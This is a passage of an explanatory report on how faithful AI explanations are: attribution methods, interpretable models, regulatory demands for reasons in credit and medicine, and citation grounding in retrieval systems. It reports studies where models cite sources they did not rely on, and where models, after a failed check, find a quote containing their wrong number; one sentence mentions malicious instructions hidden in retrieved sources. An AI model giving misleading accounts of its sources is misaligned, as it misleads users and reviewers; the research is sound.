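SHAP weakly predicted how much a feature would change the output, but not in which direction. The linear probe's plain weights predicted the direction much better.

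Averaging may account for much of this failure. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average value in the test sentences − average value in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their averages is likely to be small and its sign may be due to chance. For example, if the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.51, the score is −0.02 even though the weight is positive. SHAP scores for individual sentences did better, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was still very weak. Among the features active in a sentence, the mean correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one.

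For the nonlinear probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects. Comparing the methods only with one another would therefore have made them seem far more reliable than they were.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test in which the right answer was partly known. They added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from other sentences, and checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520, close to chance, for deleted words. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. If so, failing to find a single responsible feature doesn't mean that the model ignored the word.

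The SHAP scores explain the probe, but the effects come from GPT-2. The scores could be entirely correct about a probe that relies on features GPT-2 doesn't use, so the experiment can't establish that SHAP is at fault. The experiment is better evidence against treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model, though it covers only one layer of a small model and one task.

### Models trained to support the test

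Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, argue that developers should train models so that these tests become meaningful. In August 2026, they defined an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, means that the scores predict what an intervention will do:

|actual change in output − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the scores predict that masking "awful" will lower an output by 2.0 and it falls by 1.7, they pass with a tolerance of 0.5. The second, validity, means that training prepared the model for the intervention. By this definition, an attribution is faithful only for a stated set of interventions. Gradients can fail the first condition, and removal tests on ordinary models can fail the second.

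Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies widely during training, so inputs with masked words resemble what the model was trained on. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, both of which used at least twice as much computation in training. A model designed to be interpretable can therefore perform reasonably well, though none of these three is among the strongest models of 2026.

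Steerling-8B scores input words using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the reference input. Masking in training produces only the two ends of the path from the mask to a word, although Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along it. The model has seen the mask and "awful", but not a vector halfway between them. If all the words move along the path together, as in the usual version of the method, the scores also needn't match the effect of masking one word. In the earlier example, "boring" and "awful" got ½ each, although removing either one changed nothing. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track during training all concern concepts, so none tests whether the input scores agree with the effects of masking.

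The case for agreement is stronger for concepts. Just before the output, Steerling-8B rewrites its vector as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The named ones come from a library of more than 33,000, which includes topics as well as features of style. Because the last step is linear, the score of each possible next token splits exactly into

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

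On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of these parts, including unnamed concepts, which have no human description. If named concepts contribute 3.0, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concept share is 90%, but people can interpret only the 60% from named concepts. A name may also be incomplete, as when a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. The split begins with a vector that the rest of the transformer has already computed, so it doesn't explain why a concept was active.

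Steering showed why validity matters. After the first training run, the researchers added a concept's direction to the model's vectors and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept and for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered, even though the model used the same directions in its own calculations. The model's training had not included such interventions. The researchers then compared two short runs of further training, only one of which included steering.

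| Steerling-8B | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| After the first training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Further training without steering | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Further training with steering | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Most of the increase in the concept rating came from the further training, while practice with steering mainly improved text quality. Describing the concept in the original model's prompt had given ratings of 0.91 and 1.59. Compared with that, steering made the concept more prominent but still produced clearly worse text.

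## What do regulators require to be explained?

The law sometimes determines what an explanation has to contain. Suppose that a bank uses a model to decide on loans and refuses an applicant. People might demand three different things from the bank:

- the reasons for this decision, such as missed payments
- a basis that a person can check, such as the credit file and the lending policy
- a record of how the bank built, tested and used the model

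Meeting one of these demands doesn't meet the others. The credit file may show missed payments even though the model refused the loan because of the applicant's address. The bank's records may show that the model is right about 95% of applicants without showing why it refused this one. Attention maps, probes and attribution scores are mostly relevant to the first demand.

### The right to an explanation in EU privacy law

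In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman in Austria whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told the woman that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

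The court ruled that a company in this position must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, even if its model is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because people need a concise explanation they can understand. The court added that it may be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

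A company can find this out by changing the data and running the model again. For example, it might discover that the applicant would have passed after three more years at the same address. If a recent default and too much debt are each enough for a refusal, the company has to test correcting both together, as with "boring" and "awful" in the film review. Attribution scores are less reliable than these tests, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee the right answer about such changes. A bare list of scores might also be as hard to understand as a formula. A probe could show that a model's vectors contain the applicant's address, and an attention map could suggest that the address had some influence, but neither would show the procedure the company actually applied.

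The applicant also needs a way to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the woman's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU did not give her an automatic right to all of this. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore receive a short explanation that only the court or authority can compare with the formula.

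### The EU AI Act

This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the decision with the help of AI. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the added right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include credit assessment and recruitment. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

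Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. A bank could describe the system's role by saying that a model recommended refusing a loan and a loan officer accepted the recommendation after checking the applicant's income. An attribution score might help identify the main elements of the decision, but the bank would still need evidence that the score was correct. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect, partly because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

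The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation and design the system to log events automatically. The provider must give the organisations that use the system enough information to interpret its output, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The Act mentions that interpretation tools may help the people in charge of oversight, but it doesn't require attention maps, probes or any other particular tool.

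A log usually shows what happened and when, but not why, though it can make better explanations possible. If a bank keeps the input and the exact version of the model, an investigator can later change the input and see whether the decision changes. Without these records, the investigator may only be able to test a retrained model, which could rank the same features differently.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many obligations for high-risk systems, including systems for credit assessment. Those obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

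The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy from before the amendment, also gives 2 August 2026. The article is in a chapter on monitoring and remedies, separate from the main duties for high-risk systems, so delaying those duties need not delay the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and it would be difficult to apply before the rules for classifying systems take effect. The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions either way.

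### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the necessary score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose relevance would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

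Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. In this respect, Regulation B is less demanding than the GDPR, because a list of the right factors can be enough. An attribution method that reliably identified those factors would meet this requirement.

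The interpretation even describes two methods that closely resemble attribution with a reference input. Both are for scoring systems in which each factor earns points, and both calculate

gap = average points of a comparison group − applicant's points

The factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. The comparison group can be either the applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 100 and an applicant has 70 points:

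| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Debt | 20 | 28 | 8 | 35 | 15 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list length of residence and payment history under the first comparison, and payment history and debt under the second. Both lists comply with the rule, so the regulation allows the choice of comparison to change the reasons. When the total is a simple sum of points, each gap is also the factor's SHAP value with the opposite sign, provided that SHAP fills missing values from the same comparison group.

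The calculation is harder to apply to a neural network, which may not assign separate points to each factor. Lenders can use other methods if the results are substantially similar, but without separate points they have no obvious baseline for comparison. With a text model, the lender would also have to translate scores for tokens such as "late" and "30" into a factor such as late payments. An attention map would be a poor basis for the list because a high weight on a word doesn't show that the model relied on it.

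In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned lenders that they could not use models too complex for them to give accurate reasons for their decisions. In a note that indirectly addressed attribution methods, it added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, which may be impossible for some models.

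The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew that document along with 66 others. The agency also announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what the law requires, noting that its work overlaps with that of other federal and state authorities. But the withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B or its official interpretation, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal. A later amendment to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it changed the rules on indirect discrimination, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

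### Medical software that a clinician can check

American law uses the possibility of checking a recommendation to decide which medical software needs oversight. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which dates from 29 January and is not binding. The software must meet four criteria:

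- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports any missing information. The developer also describes in plain language how it built and validated the program. A doctor can then judge whether the treatments suit the patient. Software that fails a criterion for exemption generally counts as a medical device and is subject to FDA oversight.

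An attribution score could point the doctor to a test result that influenced the program, but it wouldn't show that the result justifies the treatment. The guideline can show that, but not that the program used the guideline to produce its list. The fourth criterion is about whether the doctor can evaluate the advice, so a faithful account of the model's computation isn't enough to meet it and isn't always needed. Probes are even less useful here, because a doctor has no medical reason to care that a diagnosis can be decoded from a vector.

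No explanation can meet the fourth criterion if there is too little time to review it. The FDA therefore treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when people have to act quickly.

### Bank guidance on model risk

American bank regulators focus more on whether a model works than on what a bank tells its customers. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and describes what a bank's own developers, users and reviewers should know about its models. Under the guidance, banks should document their models, have independent experts challenge them, compare predictions with real outcomes and keep monitoring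 the results.

The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparisons with other models. An attribution score or a probe could therefore contribute to a review. For example, a high attribution score for a customer's postcode could lead reviewers to change the postcode and rerun the model. But the regulators do not require any such measure, and they write that they will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

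The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It covers other AI models, which could include a BERT-style classifier that estimates the risk of default from text. A chatbot that writes answers for bank staff is outside its scope, but the regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves.

### Does regulation favour outside sources?

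People in regulated fields may prefer systems that cite guidelines, policies or records because a person can check those sources. Regulations support this preference in some cases but not others.

| Rule | Main demand | What an outside source can do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | Reasons | Help a person check the data, but not explain how the company used them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons and the role of the AI system | Support an explanation; the method is open |
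| AI Act, high-risk systems | Records and oversight | Help people oversee the system; the method is open |
| US Regulation B | Reasons | Support a reason, but not replace it |
| FDA, decision-support software | A basis that a clinician can check | Provide much of the basis |
| US bank guidance | Records and tests | Provide real outcomes for comparison |

The FDA's guidance supports the preference most strongly. It recommends that developers identify their sources, such as a dated guideline or published study, and most of its examples rely on such sources. But the FDA doesn't always require a published source. In one example, a program uses a patient's age and daily steps to recommend follow-up options for lung disease. It compares the patient with similar people in a database, and the doctor reviews the recommendation using a description of the method and the data.

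Regulation B is the clearest example of a rule that a citation may not satisfy. A separate American law requires lenders to disclose that they used a credit report. Under the CFPB's interpretation, this disclosure does not satisfy Regulation B's duty to give reasons. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, it must name the overdue debts. A chatbot that answered "see your credit report" would give the applicant a source to check but no reason for the refusal.

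### Interpretable models or better validation?

Two well-known papers argue that high-stakes users should depend less on explanations added to a model after training, but they recommend different alternatives. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues for models whose actual calculation people can follow. A separate explanation that always matched the original model could replace it; otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and users may not know which ones.

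Rudin's main example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

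This argument is strong for credit decisions, which often depend on a table of meaningful facts such as income and debt. A lender that uses a short list of rules can state which rule led to a refusal without needing an attribution method. The argument is less helpful for tasks such as summarising medical notes, where no short list of rules can replace a language model. Models like Steerling-8B are an attempt to narrow this gap, but their named concepts explain only the last step of the calculation. Readable rules can also be bad rules. Anyone reading Rudin's list can see that it treats a man of 20 differently from a man of 24 with the same record, but can't tell from the list whether that is fair.

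Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, doubt that current methods can explain decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show that a model responded to part of a lung in an X-ray, but the doctor still has to guess whether it responded to signs of disease or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors are likely to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. The paper instead recommends thorough validation on varied groups of patients, and compares this to the trials that lead doctors to trust medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. It accepts that explanation methods can help developers and auditors find faults in a model.

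Validation is better evidence that a model is safe to use, but it can also miss problems. Suppose a model is right for 912 of 950 patients with a common form of a disease and 38 of 50 with a rare form. Its accuracy is 95% overall but only 76% for the rare form. Testing each group separately would reveal the problem if the researchers knew which groups to compare. A doctor who can check the basis of a recommendation might also notice that a patient is an exception. This is why the FDA recommends that developers supply both validation results and information about the individual patient.

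Accuracy figures can't replace reasons in credit decisions, because applicants have a legal right to reasons. Validation is also weakest for refused applicants, who most need that right. A bank can see whether the customers it accepted repay their loans, but it usually never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

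## Do cited sources explain an answer better than the model's internals?

External grounding means tying a model's output to sources, rules or records outside the model that a person can check. For example, a doctor can check a recommended dose against a clinical guideline without knowing anything about attention heads or vectors. But even when the cited source supports the answer, the model may have relied on something else and found the source afterward.

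### From a question to a checked citation

Many systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps:

1. A search program finds passages or database entries that match the user's question, either by shared words or by comparing vectors that represent their meaning.
2. The system adds the best matches to the model's input.
3. The model writes an answer and links each statement to one of these sources, sometimes with a quote.
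4. A person or program checks whether the source exists, contains the quote and supports the statement.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to working with an open book. If someone asks when a court decided an obscure case, a model without documents may invent a plausible year, while a RAG system can take the year from a legal database.

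An answer can also be grounded in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named items, such as a link from a court decision to the statute it applies. A program can look up each link exactly, but it can't distinguish an invented citation from a real one that is missing from the graph. Suppose 95 of 100 citations are real and the graph contains 80% of the real ones. The program flags 19 real citations along with the 5 invented ones, and reports an error rate of 24% instead of 5%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the reported error rates of language models in law depend on the graph's coverage in this way.

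A fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, fully explains a decision if the rule alone makes it. If the rule only checks a model's answer, it explains why the answer passed but not how the model arrived at it. A log of the passages the system retrieved and the text the model wrote shows which passages were available to the model, but not which ones it used.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting in the twelfth week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The guideline passage it quoted confirmed the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. The table compares what a reviewer could learn from the guideline and from an attribution map of the model's input. Only the second error in the table occurred in the test.

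| Error | Cited guideline | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gives 18 mg instead of 81 mg | Shows the mismatch | May highlight the right passage despite the mistake |
| The quote doesn't mention the starting week | Shows the gap | May suggest which other passage supplied it, if any |
| The guideline is out of date | Shows this only if the reviewer looks for a newer version | Doesn't show this |
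| The patient's name affected the advice | Doesn't show this | May highlight the name |

The reviewer would still have to test what the map suggests, for example by changing the name and running the model again.

### How often do the sources support the answers?

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools whose vendors had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the tests. Some were about differences between courts or about overturned cases, and others contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool gave no real answer or no proper citation. The table shows their rounded results from March to May 2024.

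| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to have helped, but it did not eliminate hallucinations.

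Some of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. A reader who checked only that the cited decision existed would have missed this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the source. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overturned cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out cases marked as no longer valid. If so, the claims most likely to be false would be the hardest to check.

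These figures are now old, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One brief can't establish an error rate, but unsupported citations are still reaching courts. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which a real authority was cited for a claim it did not support.

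More recent studies in medicine and web research also found that a citation can pass a basic check without supporting the statement. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and the basic check was an exact quote, which they required for every claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages, and the basic check was a working link. Both studies used a language model to judge whether the citations supported the statements.

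| Test and model | Passes the basic check | Source supports the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Medicine, Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Web research, Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| Web research, GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 38.9% |

GPT-5 mini had the highest share of supported statements in the medical test but the lowest of the 11 commercial models in the web test. The tests measured support differently, but a model that does well on one task may still do poorly on another.

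Claude Opus 5 scored low in medicine mostly because its quotes left out part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections that Claude had read, and the additional evidence it found raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims, but a doctor who saw only the quotes could not have confirmed them.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls in the web test from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

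*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested whether a simple program could check the sources a model cites. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about American company filings, giving a number, a page and an exact quote. The program checked that the quote was on the page and contained the number. The best model answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with a valid quote, or 84.5% when it could retry answers that failed a check. But each model gave between 36 and 151 wrong answers that passed every check on the first attempt.

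Of these wrong answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from the wrong period or column. For example, one question was about a nine-month figure in a Bank of America filing. The model quoted the right line, which contained four numbers, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145. Telling models which check they had failed and letting them try again never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. Some models instead found a quote that contained their wrong number.

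Grounding is harder when the search misses the right source. Demir gave models excerpts from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings, or rulings, the opinion was citing. In 1,670 of 5,314 cases, no listed holding was correct, so the right answer was "none". Six text-generating models, mostly small and cheap, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these cases. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the cases that had a correct holding.

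AI can help check citations, but its warnings need checking too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, only about 41% of its warnings were correct.

### Did the model use the source it cited?

A cited source can support a statement even if the model didn't use the source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this and then looks for a passage that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.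 A reader can't detect this from the answer, because the answer would look the same if the model had used the passage.

They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model designed for RAG, using questions with five retrieved passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to a different passage and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it. The model did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

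Wallat and colleagues did not compare these results with runs where the passages had no added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan added this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They copied four words from an answer into a relevant but uncited passage. The model then cited that passage for the same statement in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the added words, it almost never cited that passage.

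In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The control also showed that one result was misleading. Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, and the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the added words, the rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the matching statement, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for citations for the selected statement, so this problem may not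 explain their 55%.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but not that the answers came from the model's memory. The model may have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker, and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

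Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. They detected no improvement in how faithfully any of the agents cited its sources, although the experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points.

### Removing and changing sources

A more direct test of reliance is to remove a source and run the model again. A new answer may differ in wording for unimportant reasons, however. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore keep the original answer and calculate how probable it is after they remove random sets of source sentences. If p is this probability, they fit the linear model

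log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. Each weight wᵢ is the attribution score of a sentence. If removing one sentence lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side falls from about 2.2 to 0, so that sentence should get a weight of about 2.2. The approach resembles LIME, with sentences instead of words. The fitting method sets many weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

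For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite found the two main sentences among 98 using only 32 random removals. Across three datasets and two models, it identified influential sentences at least as well as average attention, gradients and text similarity. It needs new removals for every answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues later avoided with AT2.

ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence can still get a high score, which helps a reviewer find the mistake. The method can also reveal influences that would not appear in any citation. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the sources, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source in more than 95% of successful attacks.

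A model may have used a source even if removing that source barely changes the answer. Suppose a model normally copies the aspirin dose from the guideline but can also produce it from what it learned in training. Removing the guideline might then leave the answer unchanged. A researcher could instead change 81 mg to 162 mg in a test copy of the guideline. If the answer changes to 162 mg, the model relied on the guideline for the dose. If it stays at 81 mg, the model may not have used the guideline, or it may have processed the new number and still produced the dose learned in training.

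### When is internal evidence still needed?

For a doctor choosing a dose, the cited guideline is usually more useful than any explanation of the model's computation. The doctor can check the guideline without access to the model and judge whether it applies to the patient. This check can reveal an error in the answer whatever caused it, and it remains valid if the developer replaces the model.

Accurate citations can hide bias. Suppose a model recommends a statin to one patient and only a change of diet to another, and the patients differ only in ethnicity. The model might support each recommendation with a real passage from the same guideline, and a doctor who saw only one patient would have no reason to suspect bias. An auditor could detect the bias by changing the ethnicity in many records and comparing the recommendations.

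The sources can also mislead. If three of five trials found no benefit from a drug and the search returned only the other two, every citation could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Poor retrieval can also seem to confirm a false premise. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case decided by another judge. They think the search probably returned this case because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

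Auditors can investigate many of these problems from outside the model by changing the patient's details, the sources or the search results. Internal evidence is most useful when they don't know what to change. For example, a probe might be able to decode ethnicity from a model's representations of names, even if the records don't mention ethnicity. That wouldn't prove that the model uses ethnicity, but it would give auditors a reason to vary the names.

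Internal evidence can also help when outside tests are ambiguous. Wallat and colleagues' experiment assumes that adding a phrase to a passage doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and they write that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. Internal evidence could also help explain why an answer stays at 81 mg after a researcher changes the guideline to 162 mg. A probe could test whether the new number reaches the vectors from which the model predicts the dose. If it does, the researcher could change those vectors to see whether the model uses the number there.
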